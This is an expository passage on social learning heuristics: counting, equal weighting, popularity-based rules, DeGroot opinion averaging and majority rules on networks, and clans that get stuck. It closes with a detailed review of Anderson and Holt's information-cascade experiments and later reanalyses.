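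The memory argument gives less support to simple counting, because adding up log-odds amounts to counting only when all the opinions are equally strong, as they are after each person has drawn one ball. The argument also relies on a steady supply of new signals. When each person has only one signal, a Bayesian must sometimes lower her probability when a neighbour's rises, as Dan did with Ann. This breaks the second restriction, so people who follow that restriction depart from Bayes' rule in more ways than forgetting.

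### Equal weights when the best weights are uncertain

Psychologists who study prediction have a different reason to favour equal weights. People usually have to estimate the best weights for a set of clues from past cases, and those estimates may be poor if there are few cases.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared ways of predicting outcomes such as students' grades. A proper linear model adds up the clues using weights calculated statistically to give the best predictions. An improper one uses weights set more crudely, which may all be equal. One of his examples predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, recounts that the result was negative for all 12 unhappy couples in one dataset and positive for 28 of the 30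 happy ones.

*Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's summary of Dawes's argument. If each clue has some predictive value and all are on a comparable scale, a formula that weights them equally is likely to predict new cases about as well as the formula that best fitted the old ones.

A calculation with three friends shows when this is true. One friend is right 80 percent of the time, the other two are each right 65 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right 78.7 percent of the time. Someone who knew these accuracies would do best to follow the first friend alone, but she would gain only 1.3 percentage points over the majority vote. Someone who did not know them could follow the friend with the best record, but she would beat the majority vote only if she picked the most accurate friend at least 91 percent of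 the time. By a rough calculation, she would need to have seen all three answer nearly fifty earlier questions to pick that reliably.

If the first friend were right 95 percent of the time and the others 60 percent, the majority would be right 81.6 percent of the time. Following the friend with the best record would then do better than following the majority if she picked the right friend more than 62 percent of the time, and she would need a much shorter record to do that. Equal weights therefore do well when the sources are similar in quality and past cases are few, and badly when one source is far better than the rest.

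The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have studied *tallying* as part of their research on simple rules. A person who tallies counts the clues in favour of each option and gives them all the same weight. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain its success by distinguishing two kinds of error. Equal weights are usually somewhat wrong, which causes a steady bias, but unlike estimated weights, they do not change with chance variation in a small sample. Across twenty prediction tasks, regression, the standard method for estimating weights, fitted the known cases better than tallying but predicted new cases less well.

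This argument does not apply when people already know the right weights. In the earlier example, where both urns contain mostly *a* balls, participants can work out from the contents that one *b* is worth almost four *a*'s. They have nothing to estimate, so equal weights only add bias. Equal weighting also does not solve the problem of copied choices.

### Following what is popular

In some economic models, people see how well each option has paid as well as how many others use it. Ellison and Fudenberg (1993), in *Rules of Thumb for Social Learning*, study people who choose repeatedly between two technologies. They look only at the latest results and ignore all earlier ones, but they may favour the more popular technology. For a new technology and an old one, the rule is:

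choose the new one if (new payoff − old payoff) > *m* × (old one's share of users − new one's share)

The number *m* is the weight users put on popularity. Suppose the new technology pays 1 more than the old one on average, but luck adds anything from −10 to +10 to the difference in payoffs each period, with every value equally likely. Some of the users reconsider their choice each period. If they ignore popularity (*m* = 0), they choose the new technology in only 55 percent of periods, and the population never settles on one technology.

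If *m* is 10, the probability that people who reconsider choose the new technology equals its current share of users plus 5 percentage points. This small advantage builds up until everyone uses the new, better technology. Popularity helps because it preserves information about past results that individuals have forgotten. If *m* is above 11, however, a new technology with very few users never catches on, because even its best results cannot make up for its unpopularity. If *m* is below 9, people keep switching. Setting *m* equal to the largest possible effect of luck, here 10, always leads to the better technology, but people would need to know how large that effect can be. Even then, progress is slow at first, because while almost nobody uses the new technology, those who reconsider choose it in only about one period in twenty.

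In Ellison and Fudenberg's *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Social Learning* (1995), people respond to popularity without intending to. Each person asks a few others what they use and how well it has done, then picks the option with the better results among those she has heard about, including her own. If everyone she asks uses the same option as she does, she stays with it. A popular option therefore has an advantage, because many people never hear about the alternative.

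A simplified case shows why the number of people each person asks matters. Suppose that half the population reconsiders each period, that everyone with the same option gets the same payoff, and that the better option pays more in 60 percent of periods. If each person asks two others, the share of a rare option roughly doubles when it does better and halves when it does worse. The better option therefore spreads even when few people have it, and the worse one dies out, until everyone has the better one.

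If each person asks only one other, a rare option's share grows by half in a good period and still halves in a bad one, so even the better option can disappear. If each person asks four others, the share triples in a good period, and even the worse option keeps coming back. Ellison and Fudenberg likewise find that asking fewer people makes uniform choices more likely, and that the whole population tends to adopt the better option when each person asks only a few others. In Abhijit Banerjee and Drew Fudenberg's model of word of mouth among fully rational people, which *Economic Models of Social Learning* (2012) summarises, asking two or more others is enough to reach the efficient outcome.

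Popularity is useful in these models because people also see payoffs, so their choices keep reflecting new information. In an information cascade, by contrast, nobody learns whether the earlier choices were right.

### Whether people follow the rules that would suit them

Ellison and Fudenberg work out what would happen if people followed these rules, but they do not show that anyone does. The other arguments do not show this either. A person who wants to save effort could count, but she could also rely on her own signal, copy the last person she saw or follow the friend with the best record. Each alternative is at least as easy as counting twelve choices and works well in some circumstances.

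The shortcuts also make different predictions. Someone who adds up log-odds gives a confident neighbour more weight than a hesitant one, while someone who tallies treats them alike. With the urns that contain mostly *a* balls, two *a*'s and one *b* point to A by counting but to B by Bayes' rule. A participant who knows what is in the urns and can still see all three draws is not short of information or memory. If she still chooses A, she probably finds the calculation too difficult or counts out of habit.

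## DeGroot averaging: how it works and how it relates to counting

Someone who counts makes one choice from one set of observations. On a network, people hear from the same neighbours repeatedly, so they also need a way to respond to each new round of opinions. Under DeGroot averaging, they respond the same way in every round.

### The rule and its origins

Each person starts with an opinion between 0 and 1, such as an estimate of the share of *a* balls in an urn. The fixed weights that she gives to her own and her neighbours' last opinions form one row of a table, the matrix *T*. The entry *T*<sub>ij</sub> is the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*. It is zero if *i* does not listen to *j*, and every row adds up to 1. If *p*(*t*) is the list of everyone's opinions after round *t*, the rule is:

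*p*(*t* + 1) = *T* *p*(*t*)

Since *T* never changes, the opinions after *t* rounds are the starting opinions multiplied *t* times by *T*.

The social psychologist John French proposed a precursor of this model in 1956, and the mathematician Frank Harary developed it in 1959. According to *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014), DeGroot's contribution in 1974 was to apply standard results about Markov processes, in which the next step depends only on the present state, to a social setting. Bikhchandani and colleagues call such models mechanistic because they specify how opinions change without deriving this from what people believe about one another.

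### When everyone ends up with the same opinion

A weighted average lies between the lowest and highest opinions it combines, so a round of averaging cannot widen the group's range of opinions. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, give two conditions that together guarantee that the range shrinks to zero.

The first is that the network is *strongly connected*, meaning that anyone's opinion can reach anyone else through some chain of listeners. Without this, two separate groups could each settle on its own opinion.

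The second condition rules out endless swapping. If two people each adopt the other's last opinion, starting opinions of 0.9 and 0.3 change places forever. The same thing happens if one person listens equally to two others who both listen only to her. Every loop of listening in that network has an even length. Convergence requires *aperiodicity*, which means that the loop lengths have no common divisor greater than 1. A strongly connected network is aperiodic if at least one person gives some weight to her own last opinion, because that creates a loop of length 1.

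When both conditions hold, the group settles on a weighted average of the starting opinions. Each person's weight in that average is her *influence*. The influences add up to 1, and they satisfy:

influence of *i* = sum over everyone *j* of (weight that *j* gives to *i* × influence of *j*)

A person is therefore influential if influential people listen to her. Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links they receive, uses a closely related calculation. If listening is always mutual and everyone weights all the opinions she hears equally, a person's influence is proportional to the number of people she listens to, including herself if she counts her own opinion.

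### A worked example with three people

Suppose that a large urn holds an unknown share of *a* balls. Ann, Bob and Carol each draw ten balls, putting each one back before the next draw, and take the share of *a* balls as their opinion. Ann draws nine *a* balls, and Bob and Carol draw three each. Ann is linked to both of the others, who are not linked to each other. Everyone gives equal weight to herself and her neighbours, so the weights are:

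| Listener | Weight on Ann | Weight on Bob | Weight on Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Bob | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Carol | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Ann listens to three people, counting herself, and Bob and Carol listen to two each. Their influences are therefore 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. The equation above confirms Ann's: 1/3 × 3/7 + 1/2 × 2/7 + 1/2 × 2/7 = 3/7. The group should settle on 3/7 × 0.9 + 2/7 × 0.3 + 2/7 × 0.3, or about 0.557, and it gets there quickly:

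| Round | Ann | Bob and Carol |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.567 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.556 | 0.558 |
| 4 | 0.557 | 0.557 |

The mean of the starting opinions is 0.5. Counting all the balls in the pooled evidence gives the same, correct estimate, since 15 of the 30 are *a* balls. Ann reaches this estimate after one round of equal averaging. Repeated averaging amounts to counting each of Ann's balls three times and each of the others' balls twice, which gives 39 *a* balls out of 70.

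The gap between 0.557 and 0.5 is large because Ann, the best-connected person, happened to draw the unusual sample. Over many repetitions, the variance of the group's error would be only about 4 percent higher than with the plain mean, so DeGroot averaging loses little information in a group this small and evenly linked.

### Right in the first round, wrong when repeated

Ann had the best possible estimate after one round and then abandoned it. Economists usually explain this by *persuasion bias*, which DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) define in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* as a failure to allow for possible repetition in the information one receives. It is redundancy neglect in a setting where people talk repeatedly.

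Their account starts with a case in which averaging is correct. Each person has an independent estimate of some quantity, equal to the truth plus a normally distributed error. Under Bayes' rule, she should average the estimates she hears, weighting each by its *precision*, 1 divided by the variance of its error. For samples of balls from the same urn, precision is proportional to the number of balls. If Bob had drawn forty balls and Ann ten, Ann should have given his opinion four times the weight of her own, which amounts to counting every ball once.

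In the second round, the estimates are no longer independent. Bob's opinion of 0.6 is the average of his own 0.3 and Ann's 0.9, so when Ann averages it into hers, she counts her own evidence a second time, and Carol's opinion makes her count it a third. If all three were Bayesian, Ann would ignore both opinions and stay at 0.5, and Bob and Carol would copy her because they would know she had already heard everyone.

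The mistake is to use the first-round weights in every later round. Agreeing to stop after one round would not have solved the problem, because Bob would then never have learned about Carol's balls. As Golub and Jackson explain, people have good reason to keep listening when their neighbours' opinions include information from people they cannot hear directly.

Bob and Carol could have solved the problem in this network by giving Ann a weight of 1/3 instead of 1/2. Each person would then have received as much total weight as they gave out, and the group would have settled on 0.5. But 1/2 is the correct first-round weight for Bob, because at first he hears only Ann and her sample is as large as his. DeMarzo and colleagues proved that a group of fixed size uses its information optimally only if its weights satisfy an exact condition, which Golub and Jackson describe as a "knife-edge restriction".

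Because of persuasion bias, a person's influence depends on how well connected she is as well as on how accurate she is. Ann's sample was no larger than Bob's, but her opinion carried 1.5 times as much weight as his.

DeMarzo and colleagues also showed that DeGroot averaging lines up people's opinions on many separate issues along a single left-right spectrum. The three-person network shows why. In each round, the difference between Bob and Carol halves, while the difference between Ann and their midpoint shrinks to a sixth of its size. If Ann starts at 0.9, Bob at 0.2 and Carol at 0.4, then after three rounds Bob and Carol are still 0.025 apart, but Ann is within 0.003 of their midpoint. The same happens on any issue about which Bob and Carol initially disagree, so Ann ends up as the moderate on all of them, whatever she originally thought.

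### Averaging probabilities is different from averaging estimates

The argument that the first round is correct applies to estimates of a quantity but not to probabilities in the two-urn task. Suppose that three people each draw an *a* ball and each give urn A a probability of 2/3. The three draws together have a likelihood ratio of 8, so the correct probability is 8/9. Averaging gives 2/3, no matter how many rounds they repeat it.

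DeGroot averaging and Eyster and Rabin's naive inference therefore lead to different errors, even though both involve counting some evidence more than once. Naive people add up log-odds, so repetition makes them increasingly certain. People who average can never become more confident than the most confident among them was at the start. They give some evidence too much weight relative to the rest, and when the opinions are probabilities, they may also end up less certain than they should be.

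People who use a rule of this form are not always naive. *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment* (Dasaratha, Golub and Hak, 2019) studies people who track a changing quantity, such as the demand for a crop. In a steady state, fully Bayesian people also combine their neighbours' past estimates using fixed weights, but they choose the weights to allow for overlap in the information behind those estimates, and some weights may be negative.

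A simplified version of their example about news shows how this works. A single source makes an estimate, and many media outlets combine it with their own independent research. Half of the outlets have good research and give it a weight of 3/4, leaving 1/4 for the source. The other half give each a weight of 1/2. With enough outlets, the errors in their own research average out, which leaves two equations:

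average of the better outlets = 3/4 × truth + 1/4 × source

average of the others = 1/2 × truth + 1/2 × source

A reader who doubles the first average and subtracts the second cancels the source's error and recovers the truth. A reader who averages all the outlets still has 3/8 of that error. If all the outlets were equally good, no reader could remove the error, however many outlets she followed. Dasaratha and colleagues find that when signals are varied enough, groups whose members do not correct for such overlaps are less accurate than Bayesians can be.

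### When averaging reaches the truth in a large network

Averaging can still work well in a large group if everyone's share of the final average is tiny, because a few repeated opinions then matter little. Golub and Jackson assume that people start with independent estimates that are right on average, and they call a growing society *wise* if its consensus converges to the truth. They prove that a society is wise if and only if the influence of its most influential person shrinks to zero as it grows.

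In the worked example, adding more people helps little if they are all linked only to Ann. With a thousand such neighbours, she listens to 1,001 people including herself, while each neighbour listens to two, Ann and themselves. Her influence falls only from 3/7 to about 1/3. If the true share of *a* balls is 0.3 and the neighbours are right on average, but Ann's sample suggests 0.9, the group settles on 0.5. Over many repetitions, the group's consensus would be about as accurate as the plain average of nine people's estimates.

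If the same 1,001 people are arranged in a circle, each linked to the person on either side, everyone has an influence of 1/1,001, so the consensus is the plain mean of all the samples. But they reach it slowly, because information moves only one place per round. Differences between opposite sides of the circle take more than 50,000 rounds to halve, whereas people in the network centred on Ann agree within a few dozen rounds. Golub and Jackson stress that a society can have speed, accuracy, both or neither.

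When attention is mutual and everyone weights her neighbours equally, disproportionate popularity is the only obstacle to wisdom. With unequal weights, influence can be harder to spot. Suppose each of a thousand followers gives a leader a weight of 1 percent and keeps 99 percent for herself, while the leader keeps 99 percent for herself and spreads the remaining 1 percent over all the followers. The leader's influence is then 1/2, because it depends on how much attention she receives relative to how much she gives back.

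A person can also be influential when hardly anyone listens to her directly. In another of Golub and Jackson's examples, people stand in a line, and each gives a weight of 90 percent to the person in front and 10 percent to the person behind. The first person gives the 90 percent to herself, and the second person is the only other one who listens to her directly. In a long line, her influence is about 89 percent.

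Golub and Jackson exclude such cases with two conditions that together are sufficient for wisdom. Roughly, no small group may receive far more attention than it gives, and none may ignore nearly all of the rest of society. These conditions are much less demanding than the exact condition for a group of fixed size, since they require only that the remaining errors vanish as the group grows.

The result also depends on everyone following the rule. If Bob never moves from 0.3, Ann's and Carol's opinions eventually converge to 0.3 too, whatever they started with. Amir, Arieli and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks*, point out that a single such person, or "bot", can draw everyone in any finite connected network to its opinion. They propose a variant in which people keep their opinion if it is within a small margin of their neighbours' average, and otherwise move only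 to the edge of that margin. In large networks that do not branch out too quickly, a bot then affects only people within a limited distance of it.

Many people may also begin with no opinion. The standard model assumes that everyone starts with an informed estimate, but in *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) only some people have a signal, and the rest take their first opinion from what reaches them. The weight of a signal then depends on how many people heard it before any other and how well connected they are. A network that would be wise if everyone had a signal may end up using only a fraction of the available signals.

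### Yes-or-no guesses

People often see only which option their neighbours favour, and not how strongly they favour it. For such cases, researchers use the *majority form* of DeGroot: a person adopts the most common guess among herself and her neighbours in the last round. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, write the two possible guesses as 1 and 0, so that averaging them gives the share of people who guessed 1:

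- If the share is above 1/2, she guesses 1.
- If it is below 1/2, she guesses 0.
- If it is exactly 1/2, she repeats her last guess.

This is the counting heuristic applied again in each round. With the symmetric urns, the first count gives the Bayesian choice, but people who keep counting make the same kind of mistake Ann made when she kept averaging.

Replacing numerical opinions with yes-or-no guesses can reverse the outcome. Suppose that Ann, Bob and Carol have the same samples as before but say only whether they think more than half of the balls are *a*. Ann says yes, and Bob and Carol say no. In the next round, Ann switches because she heard two no's. Bob and Carol each heard one yes and one no, so they repeat their last guess. All three then say no forever. When they averaged exact numbers, they all settled on 0.557 and would have said yes. The pooled balls are evenly split, so neither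 answer is better supported.

### Why a clan that agrees never changes its mind

The majority form also allows a group to get stuck. A *clan* is a group of at least two people, each of whom has at least as many links inside the group as outside it. For example, three people who are all linked to one another and each have one link to someone outside form a clan, because each has two links inside the group and one outside.

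Suppose that all three members of the triangle guess B in some round. In the next round, each member tallies four guesses: her own, those of the other two members and that of her outside neighbour. At least three of the four are B, so she guesses B again. By the same reasoning, all three guess B in every later round.

The general proof has the same form. Let a member of the clan have *k* links inside it and *m* links outside, where *k* is at least *m*. If the whole clan guessed B in the last round, at least *k* + 1 of the guesses she tallies are B and at most *m* are A. Since *k* + 1 is greater than *m*, B has a strict majority and she guesses B. This holds for every member, so the whole clan guesses B in the next round and in all later ones.

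The proof holds whichever guess is right and however the people outside the clan reason. The outsiders could all be careful Bayesians with overwhelming evidence for A, and the clan would still say B. This rigidity helps when the clan's guess is correct, because a bot outside the clan cannot change it, whereas under averaging a bot would eventually bring everyone to its own guess.

### Why exact numbers prevent this

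Suppose six people are linked in two triangles, and each person is also linked to one member of the other triangle. Each person draws ten balls. Everyone in the first triangle draws four *a* balls, and everyone in the second draws nine. The pooled evidence is 39 *a* balls out of 60, or 0.65.

If they say only whether more than half of the balls in the urn are *a*, the members of the first triangle say no and the members of the second say yes. Both triangles are clans, so they disagree forever.

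If they exchange exact numbers and average them with equal weights, each member of the first triangle moves to (3 × 0.4 + 0.9)/4 = 0.525 after one round, which is already above 0.5. The difference between the triangles halves in each round, and everyone ends up at 0.65, which is the correct estimate because all six have the same number of links.

The outside neighbour's opinion has a weight of one quarter in both cases. With exact numbers, it moves each member of the first triangle a little, and the small changes accumulate. With yes-or-no guesses, a change too small to reverse the majority is lost, so the next round starts from the same guesses.

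Somewhat finer messages help only partly. If the six people rounded their opinions to the nearest tenth after each round, opinions in one triangle would settle at 0.6 and in the other at 0.7. Chandrasekhar and colleagues show that large networks can fail to learn for this reason whenever messages have a fixed number of levels.

They also compare outcomes in very large networks where nobody has more than a certain number of links. Under fairly general conditions, people who average exact numbers all reach the right answer. So do Bayesians who exchange only yes-or-no guesses, if they know that everyone else is Bayesian. But if a fixed proportion of people follow the majority form and a lasting share of the population belongs to clans of some limited size, some people remain wrong forever. This failure comes from combining yes-or-no guesses with a rule that simply counts them.

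The share of people who get stuck need not be small. In the two-urn task, the chance that all three members of a triangle draw the misleading ball is 1/27. If everyone belonged to a triangle like the one above and followed the majority form, about one person in 27 would be stuck on the wrong urn from the first guess onward, whether the network had a thousand members or a million. Others could get stuck later if their triangles came to agree on the wrong urn.

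Clans are also likely to be common, because people's friends tend to know one another. Chandrasekhar and colleagues analyse a model in which people link mostly with others near them and, at random, with a few further away. As the network grows, the share of people in clans stays above some positive level, as long as neighbours do not become ever less likely to link. More contact between groups would help, because a group whose members have enough outside links is no longer a clan.

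### What an experiment with yes-or-no guesses can test

Researchers use the name DeGroot both for averaging neighbours' beliefs and for following the majority of their guesses, but an experiment in which participants see only binary guesses tests the majority rule. A neighbour who thinks urn A has a 51 percent probability and one who is 99 percent sure of it both say "A", so a participant who sees only their guesses cannot average their beliefs.

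The two rules also differ on clans: a clan whose members agree keeps its guess under the majority form, but under averaging of exact numbers in a connected network it changes its guess if the evidence outside is strong enough. Chandrasekhar and colleagues looked for stuck clans in India and Mexico. Finding them would be evidence that people count guesses, but it would not show that the same people would average numbers if they could see them. Golub and Jackson's result concerns exact numbers, so it gives no assurance that a group that counts guesses would do well.

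Such an experiment leaves some details open even within its own setting. A participant might keep an exact probability of A and average it each round with her neighbours' guesses, treating A as 1 and B as 0. Suppose all three members of a triangle guess B, and one of them starts at 1/3 and has an outside neighbour guessing A. She would calculate (1/3 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4, which is 1/3 again, so she would keep guessing B, as would someone who only counts guesses.

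Guesses also provide little information about the weights in *T*. A participant with two neighbours who gives herself a weight of 0.4 and each of them 0.3 always makes the same guess as one who weights all three equally, because any two of the three outweigh the third. Experimenters have to let participants report numbers to measure the weights or to test whether people average beliefs at all.

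## Anderson and Holt's laboratory test of counting

In 1997, Anderson and Holt tested counting in a setting where each person guesses once, after hearing all the earlier guesses. This lets an experimenter work out, for every decision, which urn Bayes' rule favours and which urn a counter would name. The experiment had 72 students, in 12 sessions of six. Each session had 15 periods, and in each period the students took turns at the two-urn task. A correct guess earned $2 and a wrong one earned nothing.

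Six sessions used the symmetric urns, and the other six used the asymmetric ones, in which *a* balls outnumber *b* balls by six to one in urn A and by five to two in urn B.

### Cascades with the symmetric urns

A cascade is visible only when someone draws a ball that contradicts the earlier guesses. In the symmetric sessions, cascades were possible in 56 periods and formed in 41 of them, or 73 percent. Anderson and Holt concluded that people generally used information efficiently. But counting gives the same answer as Bayes' rule for these urns, so students could have produced the same cascades by counting, without knowing the rule.

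### Urns that separate counting from Bayes' rule

With the asymmetric urns, one *b* ball is stronger evidence than three *a* balls, as calculated earlier. Suppose Ann guesses A, Bob guesses B and Carol draws an *a*. If Carol assumes each guess matches the ball that person drew, there are two *a*'s and one *b*, so counting leads her to guess A. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of urn A is only 0.42, so she should guess B.

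With six people, the two rules conflict for only four combinations of inferred and observed balls: two *a*'s and one *b*, three and one, three and two, and four and two. In each, the count favours urn A and Bayes' rule favours urn B.

The asymmetric sessions produced 540 decisions. Cascades formed in 46 of the 66 periods in which they were possible (70 percent), about as often as with the symmetric urns. Students went against Bayes' rule in 115 decisions (21 percent).

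Counting and Bayes' rule conflicted in 82 of the 540 decisions. Students made the Bayesian choice in 41 of these and the counter's choice in the other 41. They did better when the count was tied but Bayes' rule still favoured urn B, choosing correctly 66 percent of the time.

### What the mistakes cost

Anderson and Holt also found that the students earned about as much as they would have by counting. This makes sense because a perfect counter would have gone against Bayes' rule in all 82 conflict decisions and in some of the ties, but would have avoided most of the other 74 mistakes the students made.

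The rules also differ little in what they pay. The table gives the expected earnings per person over 15 periods if all six members of a group follow the same rule and use their own ball to break ties:

| Rule followed by the whole group | Symmetric urns | Asymmetric urns |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | $21.81 | $18.72 |
| Counting | $21.81 | $17.07 |
| Own ball only | $20.00 | $17.14 |
| Tossing a coin | $15.00 | $15.00 |

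Over a whole session with the asymmetric urns, a group of perfect Bayesians would earn $1.65 more per person than a group of counters. The counters would do very slightly worse than people who ignored one another. Their cascades start once one urn has two more guesses than the other, and with these urns two guesses of A are weak evidence.

### Two other biases

Anderson and Holt looked for two further departures from Bayes' rule. One was *status-quo bias*, a tendency to stay with what is already established, in this case the earlier guesses. They tested for it in cases where the evidence was evenly balanced. For example, if Ann guesses A and Bob draws a *b* from one of the symmetric urns, even a slight preference for the established choice should lead him to guess A.

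When the evidence was balanced, students went with their own ball in 57 of 68 cases, or 84 percent. Alevy, Haigh and List (2006), in *Information Cascades*, repeated both designs with students and with professionals from the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade, and their participants broke ties the same way 81 percent of the time. These results suggest that people tend to favour what they have seen for themselves when the evidence is balanced.

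*Representativeness* is the habit of judging how probable a state is by how closely the evidence resembles it. It can lead people to neglect other relevant information, such as how probable the state was beforehand. Anderson and Holt found ten decisions in which this habit and Bayes' rule implied different choices, and all ten followed Bayes' rule. But ten is a small sample. If people followed resemblance in a quarter of such decisions, there would still be a 6 percent chance that none of the ten would show it.

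### How much counting explains

Anderson and Holt called counting "the most prevalent systematic bias" in their data. They tested for three biases, and the other two hardly appeared. But students followed the count against Bayes' rule in 41 of the 115 mistaken decisions, or 36 percent. The other 74 mistakes occurred where counting gave the right answer or no answer.

Even 36 percent is probably too high, because some students would have chosen wrongly in the conflict cases without counting. When the count was tied, and so favored neither choice, 34 percent of decisions were wrong. At that rate, students would have made about 28 mistakes in the 82 conflict decisions anyway, leaving 13 that counting could explain. The error rate across all decisions outside the conflict cases was lower, at 16 percent. Using that rate instead, about 13 mistakes would have happened anyway, and counting could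 explain 28. These estimates put the share of all mistakes due to counting between 11 and 24 percent, but they are rough because the evidence was stronger in some cases than in others.

Anderson and Holt's experiment provides only weak evidence that some people habitually count and others do not. A third of the students made 29 of the 41 mistakes in the conflict cases, but the 36 students faced only 82 such decisions in total, so most had just two or three each. If every student had tossed a coin each time, the twelve with the most mistakes would still have made between 25 and 29 of them, depending on how evenly the cases were spread.

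Later authors did not always mention the other two thirds when they cited this result. Grabisch, Poindron and Rusinowska (2019), in *A model of anonymous influence with anti-conformist agents*, write that Anderson and Holt showed counting to be "the most salient bias" behind departures from Bayesian updating, without saying how many departures it left unexplained. Grebe, Schmid and Stiehler (2006), in *Do individuals recognize cascade behavior of others?*, stay closer to the data. They report that errors rose to as much as 50 percent where simple counting fails, and take this as a sign that people cannot always apply Bayes' rule to complex tasks, which leaves open what people do instead.

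### Could the mistakes be cheap random errors?

In some of the conflict cases, a wrong choice loses very little money on average. With three *a*'s and one *b*, urn A has a probability of 0.46, so a student who wrongly says A gives up 7 percentage points of accuracy, worth about 15 cents. People may not think hard for that amount. If they choose more or less at random when the urns are almost equally likely, they will make many mistakes even if they aren't counting.

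Anderson and Holt's own result is compatible with this, because 41 out of 82 is exactly what coin tossing would produce on average. Alevy and colleagues had more data, with 162 conflict decisions among about a thousand made with the asymmetric urns. Their participants made the Bayesian choice in 72 of the 162, or 44 percent (49 percent for the students and 42 percent for the market professionals). They also reported how people chose for each combination of balls, which makes it possible to compare conflict cases with others in which the evidence was just as weak:

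| Balls inferred and drawn | Probability of urn A | Choice by Bayes' rule | Choice by counting | Share making the Bayesian choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 *a*, 0 *b* | 0.55 | A | A | 76% |
| 5 *a*, 1 *b* | 0.55 | A | A | 78% |
| 4 *a*, 1 *b* | 0.51 | A | A | 76% |
| 3 *a*, 1 *b* | 0.46 | B | A | 30% |
| 2 *a*, 1 *b* | 0.42 | B | A | 46% |
| 4 *a*, 2 *b* | 0.34 | B | A | 29% |
| 3 *a*, 2 *b* | 0.30 | B | A | 52% |

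With four *a*'s and one *b*, the choice matters even less than with three and one, yet 76 percent correctly chose A. With three *a*'s and one *b*, the correct answer is B, but 70 percent still chose A. Carelessness could explain a nearly even split, but not a majority for the worse option. Across their 12 asymmetric sessions, Alevy and colleagues found significantly fewer Bayesian choices in the conflict cases than in other cases about equally close to one half.

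Random error still explains some of the non-Bayesian choices. In the same study, people were more likely to make the Bayesian choice when the evidence was stronger, as we would expect if people make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more. But after controlling for the strength of the evidence, the type of urn and the person's place in the line, a conflict between counting and Bayes' rule still lowered the chance of a Bayesian choice by 23 percentage points.

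Anderson (2001), in *Payoff Effects in Information Cascade Experiments*, compared students who received a fixed fee with students who were paid for correct guesses at a standard or double rate. Paying for correct guesses reduced errors, but doubling the payment did not reduce them further. Students improved only slightly with practice. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, used Anderson and Holt's unpublished data to compare the first two periods of each session with the last two, leaving out three sessions in which the experimenters had also drawn balls in public. Students chose correctly 84 times out of 108 in the first two periods and 89 times out of 108 in the last two.

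### Could people be following their own ball?

Huck and Oechssler raised a more serious difficulty. In the example above, Carol says A after hearing one guess for each urn and drawing an *a*. A counter would do that, but so would someone who ignored Ann and Bob. Telling the two apart requires knowing which ball each student drew.

By Huck and Oechssler's count, there were 79 conflict decisions, slightly fewer than the 82 in the original article. Arranged by the student's own ball, they look like this:

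| Student's own ball | Said A, as counting recommends | Said B, as Bayes' rule recommends |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 31 | 18 |
| *b* | 9 | 21 |

Of the students who drew an *a*, 63 percent guessed A, compared with 30 percent of those who drew a *b*. If everyone had been counting, all 79 guesses would have been A, whichever ball the student drew. The rule "follow your own ball" fits 52 of the 79 guesses, while counting fits 40 and Bayes' rule 39.

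Only nine students chose A when their own ball pointed to B. These are the only choices that matched the count and cannot be explained by students following their own ball. Nine out of 30 is more than the five expected from the 16 percent error rate found outside the conflict cases, but a difference of four decisions is weak evidence for a general claim about how people reason.

The own-ball rule also undermines part of the evidence for Bayes' rule. More than half of the Bayesian choices in the table, 21 of 39, came from students who could have reached them by following their own ball. Huck and Oechssler point out that the rest could have come from another shortcut. One urn is one-seventh *b* balls and the other two-sevenths, so a student can check which fraction is closer to the share of *b*'s among the balls she has inferred and drawn. With two *a*'s and one *b*, the share is a third, which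 is closer to two-sevenths, so she says B. This shortcut gives the same answer as Bayes' rule for every combination that could arise in the experiment, and it is far easier to use.

Across all the asymmetric decisions, including the easy ones, Bayes' rule fits better than the own-ball rule, by 78.8 percent to 71.8 percent, so people did not ignore one another altogether. They seem to have relied on their own ball mainly when the right answer was hard to find, and the same pattern appeared in later experiments.

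### When following one's own ball is reasonable

A student may also have good reason to doubt the earlier students' guesses, and with the asymmetric urns, even modest doubt can change which urn she should guess.

Suppose Carol again has seen one guess of A and one of B and has drawn an *a* ball. If Ann and Bob always announce the urn that their balls point to, the odds on A are 1.2 × 0.5 × 1.2, or 0.72, and she should say B. If each of them instead has a one-in-six chance of announcing the other urn by mistake, Bob's guess of B becomes much weaker evidence, because both urns contain mostly *a* balls and he may well have drawn one and announced the wrong urn. The likelihood ratio of his guess rises from 0.50 to 0.73, while that of Ann's guess of A falls only from 1.20 to 1.15. The odds on A are then 1.15 × 0.73 × 1.2, just over 1, and Carol should say A.

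A mistake rate of one in six is plausible. In the sessions run by Alevy and colleagues, people who chose first, and so had only their own ball to go on, guessed against it 24 percent of the time when it was an *a* and 15 percent when it was a *b*. Some of the choices that Anderson and Holt classed as errors may therefore have been sensible responses to other people's errors. Doubts about other people's choices would also make a student with a *b* ball more inclined to say B, as most of them did.

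### What remains for counting

In the conflict cases, Alevy and colleagues found that 74 percent of people made the Bayesian choice when it agreed with their own ball, but only 31 percent did when it went against their ball. The corresponding figures in Huck and Oechssler's table are 70 and 37 percent. Alevy and colleagues concluded that the simple rule of using one's private information describes behaviour in these cases better than Bayes' rule.

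But their data also contain the best evidence that the count had some effect of its own. With the asymmetric urns, some people held a ball that favored the opposite of the Bayesian choice, so the own-ball rule would have led all of them to choose differently from a Bayesian. Of these people, 57 percent made the Bayesian choice when the count agreed with it or was tied, compared with 31 percent when the count also favored the opposite choice.

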